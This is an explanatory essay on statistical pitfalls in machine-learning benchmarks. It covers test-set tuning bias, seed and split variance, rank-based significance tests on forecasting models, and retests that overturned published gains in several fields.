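With 1,000 test items and an accuracy of 80%, σ is 1.26 points. For K = 30, √(2 ln 30) is 2.61, so on average the best score is too high by at most about 3.3 points. If the errors were independent, the expected excess would be about 2.6 points. Trying more configurations raises the bound slowly, to 4.7 points for K = 1,000. The size of the test set matters more. With 50,000 items and 30 configurations, the bound is under half a point.

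The real bias is usually much smaller, because configurations tested on the same items share most of the sampling error in their scores. The shared part depends on how easy the test happens to be. It raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which configuration wins. The rest of the error is specific to each configuration. If two equally good configurations disagree on a share d of the n test items, this individual part has a standard deviation of √(d/(2n)). With d = 6%, as for classifiers A and B, this is 0.55 points instead of 1.26, and the bound falls from 3.3 points to 1.4. Zhang and Zhao, for example, measured a bias of only 0.27 points in their AutoML system, about a fifth of the simple bound.

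#### Learning from earlier scores

The calculation assumes that people fix the K configurations in advance, but in practice they look at the scores before deciding what to try next. Mania and colleagues explain that this can in theory cause much larger errors. With k models fixed in advance and n test items, the error grows like √(log k / n), but combining models according to their test scores can produce a bias of about √(k/n). Ignoring constant factors, 100 models and 10,000 test items give an error of about 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

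Similarity between models limits this damage too. For models chosen in advance, the standard calculation guarantees that 257,397 classifiers could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score probably within 1 percentage point of the true accuracy. Allowing for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues also proved a tighter limit for models chosen in response to earlier test scores, but it depends on the similarity among all the models somebody might have tried, which is hard to check.

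### What happens if researchers tune on the test set?

Tuning on the test set is common, although textbooks forbid it. The organisers of some benchmarks withhold the official test labels, so researchers tune on the public validation set and report their scores on the same data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, give examples from widely used code, including the original programs for the language models BERT and RoBERTa. They then trained 36,000 models to measure the consequences.

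The researchers used five benchmarks: the CIFAR-10 photographs, the small artificial dataset MNIST-1D, and three language tasks, RTE, MRPC and CoLA. For each benchmark, they ran 30 searches on each of eight architectures, with a new random split of the data each time. Each search trained 30 random configurations. From the same 30 trained models, they picked one configuration by validation score and one by test score, then compared their test scores. Any difference must therefore come from the selection rule.

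The table gives this difference in percentage points. The last column is σ√(2 ln K) for K = 30, calculated from each test set's size and the average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Average inflation | Lowest and highest of 8 models | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 0.72 and 1.56 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08 and 0.18 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 1.26 and 2.81 | 5.4 |
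| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 0.99 and 1.58 | 3.5 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.20 and 0.85 | 2.3 |

Tuning on the test set inflated the average score of all 40 models, by between a fifth and just over a third of the bound on each benchmark. The inflation was smallest on CIFAR-10, which has by far the largest test set. It fell so far below the bound partly because the validation score often led to the same choice as the test score. Tuning on the validation set and tuning on the test set produced identical test scores in 48% of the searches on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D, almost always because both picked the same configuration. On MRPC this happened in only 13%.

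Tuning on the test set changed rankings much more when only one model was tuned that way. Fregonara and colleagues first tuned one model at a time on the test set and left its rivals with validation-based tuning. This moved 18 of the 40 models up the ranking. On RTE, for example, BERT's score rose from 67.85% to 69.60%, taking it from fifth place to third. When they tuned every model on the test set, only 2 of the 40 moved up, each by one place. Both had trailed the model they passed by 0.3 points or less, and the winner stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

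Tuning on the test set therefore seriously confounds a comparison if only one model is tuned that way, but mostly raises all the scores if every model is. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can meaningfully compare test-tuned results with one another if they disclose how they tuned the models.

That is reasonable for experiments like theirs, but these rankings are averages over 30 searches, and most papers report one. Within a single search, tuning everything on the test set reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the benchmark. Two searches on different splits, without test-set tuning, ranked more pairs differently, between 2.5 and 7.2. For a paper with one search and one split, the choice of split is therefore a bigger risk to the ranking than test-set tuning.

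They also point out that the inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 35 of the 40 models. Even inflation this small can still distort a comparison, because it always helps a model, whereas variation between runs can help or hurt and tends to average out over many datasets. A model with a false advantage of half a point on every dataset could win most of the close comparisons.

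The result also depends on how the models were tuned. All had the same budget of 30 configurations, and the search did not use earlier scores. A team that tried 300 configurations of its own model, or adjusted it by hand after each test, could gain more than its rivals. All five tasks were classification, so the result may not hold for forecasting. Fregonara and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that the problem may be worse in regression, which includes forecasting.

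### New test sets for old benchmarks

Fregonara and colleagues studied single searches, but a popular benchmark receives submissions from thousands of people over many years. The most direct way to check for accumulated overfitting is to collect a new test set in the same way as the old one.

Recht and colleagues tested existing models on new images for CIFAR-10 in 2018 and for ImageNet in 2019. According to a summary by Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images. If years of selection had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had seen the most test scores. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, as Mania and colleagues note, and the new scores were close to a linear function of the old ones. Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to small differences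 between the old and new images.

The 2026 experiments also support that explanation. Fregonara and colleagues retested their CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 of the new images. The average accuracy of models tuned only on validation data fell from 93.9% to 86.2%, so tuning on the test set can't have caused the drop. The eight architectures also stayed in the same order, except for one neighbouring pair that swapped places and was separated by 0.16 points on the new images. Models tuned on the test set scored 86.1%. They had lost their 0.12-point advantage on the old data, but the tuning had not visibly harmed them.

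These findings give reason to trust rankings on large image benchmarks, but less reason to trust those on small test sets such as RTE, which had about 500 examples here, or the Illness forecasting data, which had 98 overlapping windows. They also concern ordinary research, in which people try sensible models and publish the better ones. Someone who deliberately tunes a model on the test data can distort rankings more. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 audit in which Koleiev and colleagues did this with one model on a drug-discovery leaderboard and reached the top ranks.

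### Correcting the scores of tuned language models

Much current tuning changes a language model's prompt rather than its weights. Developers try many prompts on benchmark questions and report the best prompt's score. That score is again a maximum over noisy scores, and the search becomes adaptive when a program uses earlier results to write new prompts.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured the problem with 11 open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They generated prompts with two tuning methods, random search and a program called DSPy, at four budgets. Their proposed correction, SIREN, starts once the search has ended and works as follows:

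1. Freeze the shortlist of prompts and take a set of questions that the search did not use.
2. Split these questions at random into two halves.
3. Score every prompt on the first half, and give prompts with higher scores more weight.
4. Compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the second half.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

They compared this with two simpler reports. One picks the best prompt and reports its score on the same questions. The other picks the best prompt on one half and scores it on the other, again averaged over repeated splits. The table shows how far each report was, on average, above or below a reference value, in percentage points:

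| Questions and tuning method | Best prompt, same questions | Best prompt, other half | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Part of the +3.06 in the first column is a real gain rather than selection bias. The reference value is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting rule, which gives each prompt a weight proportional to e^s, where s is its accuracy between 0 and 1. Two prompts with accuracies of 0.40 and 0.30 would get weights of 0.52 and 0.48, so the reference is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Someone who deploys the best prompt should expect to beat that average.

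Comparing the first two columns gives a better estimate of the bias, because both report a single winning prompt. They differ by 0.73 to 0.93 points in all four rows. Even this may be slightly too high, since choosing with half the questions sometimes leads to a worse prompt.

The choice of reference also affects the practical conclusions. The model Yi-1.5 scored 0.196 on mathematics with its default prompt. After DSPy tuning with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, SIREN gave 0.193, which suggests that tuning did not help. The best prompt scored 0.214 on the half of the questions used to choose it and 0.211 on the other half. A developer who can deploy the best prompt would probably gain from tuning, and 0.211 is the most relevant figure.

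Other methods also correct for repeated use of a test set. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from 2015, is a leaderboard that limits what participants can learn from submissions that do not improve on their previous best. Dwork and colleagues proposed adding noise to the reported scores, which in the worst case squares the number of tests a test set allows. Both methods need an organiser who keeps the test data private, so they can't protect public datasets such as ETTh2. For those, making choices on one part of the data and scoring on another is simpler, and it works as long as the developers have not already looked at the second part.

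## When is a difference larger than the luck of seeds and datasets?

Researchers who make all their choices on validation data avoid selection bias, but their scores would still change if they repeated the experiment. A new seed, data split or hyperparameter search would change the result a little, and a different collection of datasets might change it a lot. A small lead is good evidence that a method is better only if it is larger than these changes.

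### Why repeating the seed isn't enough

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured several sources of variation on five tasks: classifying photographs, segmenting images, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they did 200 training runs, varying only that source. They also repeated complete hyperparameter searches 20 times.

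| Source | What changed between runs | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which examples were used for training and testing | Largest |
| Initial weights | The random starting values | Usually less than half the variance of the data split |
| Data order | The sequence of training examples | About the same as initial weights |
| Hyperparameter search | The random trials, or small shifts in the search grid | About the same as initial weights, on average |

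The last row compares the results of finished searches. Results from arbitrary configurations differ much more, as Omi and colleagues found in offline policy learning. For the classification tasks, the effect of the split was close to the standard error of an accuracy score, so the limited size of the test set explains most of that effect.

Researchers who repeat their runs usually change only the seed. Suppose the split moves a model's score by a standard deviation of 1.0 point and the seed moves it by 0.5 points, independently. The typical error of an average over ten runs is then

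- √(1.0² + 0.5²/10) = 1.01 points with ten seeds on one split
- √((1.0² + 0.5²)/10) = 0.35 points with a new seed and a new split each time

Someone who changed only the seed would see a standard deviation of 0.5 and report a standard error of 0.16, less than a sixth of the real error. Comparing two models on the same split cancels only part of this error, because the split may suit one of them better.

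Bouthillier and colleagues give a general formula. If V is the variance of a single run and ρ is the correlation between runs that share a split or tuned settings, the average of k runs has variance

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρV

As the number of runs grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρV. In their experiments, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two fully independent repetitions, each with its own data split and hyperparameter search.

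A hundred fully independent repetitions, each with its own hyperparameter search, took 1,070 hours, while a hundred runs that shared one search took 21 hours. In runs that share a search, varying the split, the data order and the other random choices along with the initial weights takes no more compute than varying the initial weights alone. Depending on the task, 100 runs varied in this way were as precise as 2 to 100 independent repetitions.

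These experiments are several years old and don't include forecasting, where many papers still don't even vary the seed. Yu and colleagues, for example, used only one seed for their main results, so readers can't calculate from those results how often their model would win a repeated comparison.

### The probability that A beats B

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating exactly that. They train A and B on k different splits, with new random choices each time, and count the wins:

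P(A > B) = (number of runs in which A scores better) / k

If the models are equally good, P(A > B) is 0.5. They conclude that A is better only if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and its upper end is above 0.75, their threshold for a difference large enough to matter.

| Runs won by A | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval | Conclusion |
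|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 50 | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.74 | Could be chance |
| 300 of 500 | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.64 | Real but small |
| 33 of 50 | 0.66 | 0.53 to 0.79 | Passes |
| 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.69 to 0.91 | Passes |

The rule is more lenient than it sounds. In the third row, A passes with an estimate of 0.66 because a true value above 0.75 only has to be consistent with the data.

A 0.75 probability that model A outscores model B in a run corresponds to a fairly small lead. If their scores are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, A's average is about 0.95σ higher.

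They then simulated comparisons using the variances they had measured. Comparing one run of each model produced about 10% false positives and missed about 75% of the differences large enough to matter. Averaging 50 runs and requiring a lead of about 2σ, the average published improvement on their tasks, kept false positives below 5% but missed about 90% of those differences. The proposed rule produced about 5% false positives and missed about 30%.

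The averages did badly because the threshold was too high. A lead of 2σ means A beats B in about 92% of single runs, so the rule rejects most real improvements with a P(A > B) between 0.75 and 0.92. A standard t-test also compares averages, but it avoids this problem by setting the threshold from the variance and the number of runs.

### Which datasets and horizons count?

Repeated runs on one dataset can't show whether A would win on another. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on this for long-term forecasting in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They compared eight models on 14 datasets and trained about 5,000 networks in their hyperparameter searches. They found that slight changes to the set-up or the metric could overturn the belief that new models were advancing the field.

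The detailed figures below come from the study's 2025 preprint, which covered five models (DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer) and more than 3,500 networks. Brigato and colleagues tuned each model's look-back, learning rate, number of layers and width in 40 trials per dataset, using successive halving to stop weak trials early. They then trained the chosen configuration with three seeds and reported results at the four usual horizons.

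The appendix lists look-backs of up to 720 steps, although the main text gives 512 as the maximum. According to the appendix, most models had 384 possible configurations, but TimeMixer had only 192 because its larger versions needed too much memory. Forty trials could therefore cover about a fifth of TimeMixer's search space and a tenth of most other models'. Repeating the search for some of the models and datasets at horizon 96 gave nearly the same errors, apart from a few cases.

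The seed usually mattered little, with some large exceptions. On the BeijingAir dataset at horizon 96, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.518 with its best seed but averaged 1.667 over three seeds. It ranked second of the five models by best seed and last by average.

The choice of datasets had a large effect on the average errors. These are the MSEs over all horizons, with and without the brain recordings in MotorImagery; the second column follows from the preprint's results for each dataset:

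| | All 14 datasets | Without MotorImagery |
|---|---|---|
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.483 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 |
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 |

Removing one dataset, MotorImagery, cuts iTransformer's lead over TimeXer from 0.142 to 0.003. iTransformer is much better on that dataset, which matters for forecasting brain signals, but the average over 14 datasets makes it look better in general. TimeMixer's very high average also comes from a single setting. On the Exchange dataset at horizon 336, its best seed scored 1.58, but the average over three seeds was 134,815 because at least one of the other two failed badly.

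Brigato and colleagues also removed each of the four horizons in turn, and three different models came first, depending on which horizon they left out.

How researchers group datasets can also change the result. Suppose a new model loses on all four ETT datasets and wins on Weather and Electricity, so it wins 2 of 6 comparisons, or 33%. If its developers average the four ETT results into one, it wins 2 of 3, or 67%. Brigato and colleagues found a published example in which averaging four similar datasets raised the new model's share of wins from 33.3% to 71.4%. The higher figure also averages over horizons, so grouping may not explain the whole rise. Treating the ETT datasets as one is reasonable because they all come from electricity transformers, but researchers should decide to do so before they see the scores.

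### iPatch and the Friedman test

Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, to show how a new model can appear to be the best without good evidence. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It cuts each input window into cycles, such as days, then applies attention between channels within each cycle and between the cycles of each channel.

They compared the six models by average rank. On each dataset, the best model gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 6, and tied models share the average of their ranks. Averaging ranks instead of errors over the datasets prevents a single failure like TimeMixer's from dominating the result, since the worst possible rank is 6 however large the error.

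| | Average rank |
|---|---|
| iPatch | 3.07 |
| TimeXer | 3.43 |
| PatchTST | 3.50 |
| TimeMixer | 3.57 |
| DLinear | 3.71 |
| iTransformer | 3.71 |

iPatch has the best average rank and the second-best average MSE, 0.604. Many papers would present that as a new state of the art. Meanwhile iTransformer, which has the best average MSE, shares last place by rank.

The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If all k models were equally good, each would have an expected rank of (k + 1)/2, which is 3.5 for six models. With N datasets and average ranks R_j, the test statistic is

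χ² = [12N / (k(k + 1))] · Σ (R_j − (k + 1)/2)²

For 14 datasets and six models, the factor in front is 4. The squared distances from 3.5 add up to 0.286, so χ² is 1.14, well below the 11.07 it would have to exceed to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is 0.95, so six equally good models would produce ranks at least this far apart in about 95% of such experiments. The order of the models in the table is therefore no evidence that iPatch is the best.

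This doesn't prove that the models are equal, because 14 datasets can detect only large differences in rank. Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, describe the usual next step, the Nemenyi test, which people run only if the Friedman test finds a difference. Two models differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

q · √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

For six models at the 5% level, q is 2.85, which gives a critical difference of 2.0 ranks. iPatch leads the lowest-ranked models by only 0.64 ranks. If that gap persisted, about 138 datasets would be needed for it to be significant.

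Another weakness of average ranks is that the gap between two models depends on which others are in the comparison. If A beats B on a dataset, they are one rank apart, but adding a model that scores between them makes the gap two ranks. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) showed this with seven real classifiers on 54 datasets. Whether two classifiers differed significantly could depend on which of the other five were included, even though the two classifiers' accuracies stayed the same. Comparing two models directly avoids this problem.

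### Eleven wins out of fourteen

The sign test is the simplest direct comparison, because it only counts the datasets that each model wins. If two models are equally good, each should win a dataset with probability 0.5, like a coin toss. iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. The probability of winning 11 or more by chance is

P(X ≥ 11) = (364 + 91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 470 / 16,384 ≈ 0.029

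The four numbers in the bracket count the ways to win exactly 11, 12, 13 and 14 datasets.

This is the one-sided p-value, which is appropriate if the researchers decided beforehand to test only whether iPatch was better. A two-sided test also counts results just as extreme in iTransformer's favour, which doubles the value to 0.057. Brigato and colleagues report 0.05 and call the result significant, but at the 5% level it is significant only in the one-sided test.

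The iPatch comparison was also one of 15, since six models form 15 pairs. Even if all six models were equally good, 15 two-sided tests would produce on average 15 × 0.057 = 0.86 results at least this lopsided. Holm's procedure, a standard correction that Rajabinasab and colleagues describe, compares the smallest of the 15 p-values with 0.05/15 = 0.0033. iPatch would have needed 13 wins to meet that threshold.

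The preprint presents the difference between iPatch and iTransformer as the one significant entry in a table of all 15 pairs, so it is best treated as a promising result that needs to be confirmed on new datasets. If the team had planned only that test, and only in one direction, 0.029 would be the right figure with no correction. That comparison was the obvious one to make, because the team designed iPatch as an upgrade of iTransformer.

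The sign test also counts every win or loss equally, whatever its size. iPatch wins on 11 datasets, yet its average MSE is higher than iTransformer's, 0.604 against 0.570. Nearly all of this difference comes from MotorImagery, where iPatch scores 2.13 and iTransformer 1.69. On ETTh2, iPatch wins by 0.3779 to 0.3784, a gap far too small to establish with three seeds.

Brigato and colleagues follow earlier advice against counting only the wins that are significant on their own, because this adds an arbitrary cut-off and makes the test less reliable. A win that could have gone either way, like the one on ETTh2, adds noise without favouring either model.

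The Wilcoxon signed-rank test uses more of the information by ranking the differences between two models by size, so that a large win counts for more than a tiny one. Rajabinasab and colleagues go further and multiply each model's rank on a dataset by

(best score − worst score) / (model's score − worst score)

so that a model close to the best keeps its rank and one close to the worst gets a large penalty. In one of their invented examples, A beats B by 0.95 to 0.50 on 20 datasets and loses by 0.94 to 0.95 on 20 others. Ordinary ranks put the two level, while the weighted ranks favour A.

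Their evidence comes from artificial scenarios, and the formula could let one dataset decide the whole average, which ranks were meant to prevent. If the best score on a dataset is 0.95 and the worst is 0.300, the formula multiplies the rank of a model that scores 0.301 by 650.

### What significance tests leave out

A significance test can't show why a model won. Suppose a new model uses RevIN normalisation, the baseline doesn't, and normalisation helps on all 14 datasets. The new model could win on all 14, with a two-sided p-value of 0.0001, even if its architecture added nothing. More seeds or datasets would only make the false conclusion look more certain. Researchers therefore have to remove such confounds before they can use a test to judge the architecture.

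Using few datasets causes the opposite problem, since a real improvement may be unable to reach statistical significance. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers typically use only three to five datasets. Even if a model wins on all five, the sign test gives a two-sided p-value of 2/2⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the 5% threshold. They mention an alternative by Dror and colleagues, which tests each dataset separately and accepts a method only if it improves on all of them, after correcting for the number of tests. This works better with few datasets, but the correction becomes severe with many.

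The sign test also assumes that the datasets are independent, but the usual forecasting datasets aren't. ETTh1 and ETTm1 contain the same measurements at different intervals, as do ETTh2 and ETTm2. iPatch beat iTransformer on all four. If we count each pair once, iPatch has 9 wins out of 12 and the two-sided p-value rises from 0.057 to 0.15. If we count all four as one dataset, it has 8 wins out of 11 and the p-value is 0.23.

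A p-value also means little if somebody picked the datasets after seeing the results. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a large collection of classification datasets, showed this with a deliberately silly method that discards the first quarter of every series and compares the rest in the standard way. The method beat the baseline on all 20 datasets shown, but was clearly no improvement on the full archive. A sign test on those 20 wins would give a one-sided p-value of about one in a million. But a method that won on half of 85 datasets by luck would have about 42 wins, more than enough to pick 20 from.

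Readers usually can't tell whether researchers chose a subset of datasets honestly. Researchers can remove this doubt by using every dataset in an established collection or by naming the ones they chose before running any experiments.

### Can small gains still matter?

Developers can reasonably object that these standards would reject many useful improvements. At least nine of iPatch's eleven wins over iTransformer were by less than 3%. Gains of that size can add up. Ten successive 1% improvements reduce the error by almost 10%, although a benchmark with 14 datasets might not confirm any one of them.

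The 0.75 threshold also doesn't account for the time and expense of changing models. If A's average score is 0.3σ better than B's, A scores higher in about 58% of single-run comparisons. That is well below 0.75, but someone who could use either model with the same time and expense should still choose A. If A takes ten times as long to train, a 58% chance of a better result is a small gain for the extra time.

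Developers need to show that a small gain is real. Detecting a lead of 0.3 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 174 runs of each model if the runs are independent. Training both models on the same splits can reduce this number considerably. Without enough runs, ten successive reported gains of 1% may be mostly lucky results, which don't add up to a better model.

A gain can be real and still have little practical value. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto warn that lower error on fixed datasets and horizons is becoming the goal of forecasting research, when it should be a way of judging forecasts. An electricity company might value a reliable 1% reduction in error on its own demand data, but the same reduction in average error across brain recordings, rainfall and exchange rates is much weaker evidence that the company should switch models.

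## What happened when reported gains in other fields were retested?

Retests have overturned published rankings in fields other than forecasting. In research on optimizers, LoRA and adversarial training, better settings for the older method removed much or all of the reported gain. The older cases below involve outdated models, but they show that many different mistakes can produce the same kind of false gain.

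### Four earlier retests, 2019 to 2024

A recommender system predicts which films, articles or products a person will choose. Papers from 2015 to 2018 reported that neural networks did this better than older methods. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 such papers and could reproduce the results of only seven. They ran those seven methods with the developers' code and published hyperparameters, and compared them with simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users had chosen. They tuned each baseline by searching 35 configurations and scored it the same way as the neural methods. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to these baselines.

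One of the six, CMN, had beaten every rival in its original paper. In the retest, on a dataset of scientific articles, it placed the right item in its top five in 80.7% of cases, compared with 82.3% for a simple graph-based method. On another dataset, CMN scored 42.0%, while recommending the most popular items to everyone scored 54.3%.

Like poorly tuned baselines, an unrepresentative test set can produce a false gain. Another method, SpectralCF, beat the best baseline by about 50% on the film ratings its developers had published, but their test set favoured popular films far more than a random split would. On new random splits, its recall was 0.184, compared with 0.185 for recommending the most popular films.

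Retesting confirmed only part of the gain reported for the seventh method, Mult-VAE. It beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20%, but its lead over SLIM, a linear model from 2011, depended on the metric. With 50 recommendations per user on the Netflix data, Mult-VAE found 41.4% of the relevant films, compared with 40.0% for SLIM. SLIM was slightly ahead on a score that gives more credit for placing relevant films near the top of a list of 20. An extended version of the study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

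Researchers in image-similarity learning train networks to place similar pictures close together. Many of their papers reported more than doubling the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, gave 14 methods the same pretrained network, image preprocessing and optimizer. They tuned each with 50 trials, using cross-validation within the training data, and averaged ten final runs. The table shows how often, in percent, the nearest picture belonged to the right class:

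| | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Best newer method | 67.7 | 85.5 | 76.2 |

Some of the original papers used a stronger pretrained network for the new method than for its rivals, and most had no validation set and chose models by test score. Many also copied low scores for the contrastive loss from an implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. Musgrave and colleagues call the trend since 2006 relatively flat, which is a little too harsh, because gains of 3 to 4 points remained on cars and products, and the 95% confidence intervals were at most about 0.4 points either side. A shared batch size of 32 also held back FastAP, which caught up with the other methods on birds when the batch size was 256.

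In graph learning, the disputed claim was that Transformers are much better at tasks that depend on distant nodes. Their attention can connect any two nodes directly, while message-passing networks send information only between neighbours. Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023), in *Where Did the Gap Go?*, retuned three message-passing networks and a Transformer called GPS, with the same limit of 500,000 parameters for each:

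| Dataset | Best message-passing network, before | GPS, before | Best message-passing network, after | GPS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func (higher is better) | 0.607 | 0.654 | 0.686 | 0.653 |
| Peptides-struct (lower is better) | 0.336 | 0.250 | 0.246 | 0.251 |
| PascalVOC-SP (higher is better) | 0.287 | 0.375 | 0.388 | 0.444 |
| COCO-SP (higher is better) | 0.264 | 0.341 | 0.292 | 0.388 |

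The Transformer's lead disappeared on the two peptide datasets, mainly because of a change to the last part of the network, which turns the processed graph into a prediction. The earlier message-passing networks had a single linear layer there, and adding a second layer closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct. GPS hardly benefited, because its earlier layers could already process information about the whole graph nonlinearly.

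The other two datasets come from images, and earlier researchers had not normalised the input features. Normalisation and tuning improved every model. They reduced GPS's lead on PascalVOC-SP from 0.088 to 0.056 but increased it on COCO-SP from 0.077 to 0.096, so a fair retest can also make a real advantage larger.

On a fifth dataset, the ranking depended on the scoring method. GPS led only after Tönshoff and colleagues stopped counting meaningless links from a node to itself as possible answers. It is also unclear whether the remaining leads come from using distant nodes. In *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks*, Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmark scores are not a robust test of the use of distant nodes, and propose measuring the range of a model's interactions directly.

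Medical image segmentation models mark organs or tumours in a scan. nnU-Net, released in 2018, automatically configures a convolutional network for each dataset. Later papers claimed to beat it with Transformers or with Mamba, a newer kind of sequence-processing layer. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) retested these models on six datasets, using the same data splits and one processor with 40 gigabytes of memory for each training run. Scores measured how well each model's marked region overlapped with the correct one, with 100 for a perfect match.

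U-Mamba's gain came from a confound that one extra run could expose. Its developers had added Mamba layers to a network with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and compared it with an nnU-Net that had none. Isensee and colleagues also ran the residual network without Mamba. Averaging their results over the six datasets gives 86.77 for the original nnU-Net, 87.07 for the residual network and 87.05 for the better version of U-Mamba:

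87.05 − 86.77 = (87.07 − 86.77) + (87.05 − 87.07) = 0.30 − 0.02

All four Transformers scored lower than the original nnU-Net on five of the six datasets, although two scored higher on the sixth, ACDC. The clearest gain to survive retesting came from MedNeXt, a convolutional network that uses ideas from Transformers. Its faster version averaged 88.12 but took 68 hours to train on one dataset, compared with 9 for the original nnU-Net. A larger nnU-Net that trained for 66 hours averaged 87.58, which reduced MedNeXt's lead from 1.35 points to about 0.54 at nearly equal training time. Part of the remaining lead came from the resolution to which the program resampled the scans.

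The team that ran this retest also develops nnU-Net and tested most of the rival models inside it, which could have favoured the team's own design. But SwinUNETR, one of the Transformers, scored higher inside nnU-Net than in a competing framework on five of the six datasets, so nnU-Net did not obviously handicap that model.

### Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning

In early 2025, many groups tried to make small language models better at mathematics through reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. The groups often started from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. They often tested on AIME'24, which has 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

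Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how much scores vary for the same trained model. A language model picks each word at random according to the probabilities it predicts, so the random seed affects testing as well as training. Temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words, and the top_p setting excludes the least likely ones.

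| What changed | Largest variation in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Seed | 15 |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 |
| top_p, from 0 to 1 | 8 |
| Computer cluster | 8 |

Any of these could produce a false gain larger than most of the improvements under discussion. The last figure is probably partly due to chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and ten runs are averaged on each of five identical clusters, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 4 points.

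The prompt also affected scores. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower without the conversation format used in their training. Earlier work suggested that some base models, which lack this training, do better without that format. Using the same prompt for every model can therefore be as unfair as using the same learning rate. A low limit on answer length also reduced scores, because it cut off the reasoning before the model reached a result.

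For the retest, Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same software and type of processor for every model, but chose suitable decoding settings and prompts for each. They averaged ten seeds on the smaller tests and three on the others. These are some of the results in percent:

| | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 51.8 |
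| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |

The retest found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, despite reported gains of 10% to 15% on AIME and other tests. It confirmed DeepScaleR's gains, which were about 8 points on both sets of AIME problems.

Hochlehnert and colleagues go too far when they suggest that recent gains on AIME'24 all fall within the normal variation of R1-Distill. They compare averages of ten runs with the spread of single runs. The difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 2 points, and FastCuRL leads by 7.6, so lucky sampling is a poor explanation. But we can't learn from more seeds whether the lead would carry over to other problems, and on AIME'25 it shrank to 4.7 points.

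The evidence of overfitting to AIME'24 is stronger for two models based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's AIME'24 score from 20.7% to 30.7% with the LIMR method and 28.0% with Oat-Zero. On AIME'25, the base model scored 8.7%, the LIMR model 7.8% and the Oat-Zero model 8.8%. Both methods still produced large gains on MATH500, a test with 500 problems, where the score rose from 64.3% to 76.5% with LIMR and 79.4% with Oat-Zero. Reinforcement learning had therefore improved the models, but their AIME'24 scores were a poor guide to which other tests they would do better on.

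Open Reasoner Zero, which also began from a base model, was another success. It raised the MATH500 score from 64.6% to 83.9% and the AIME'25 score from 0% to 15.7%. It also beat the instruction-tuned version of the same base model on five of the six tests.

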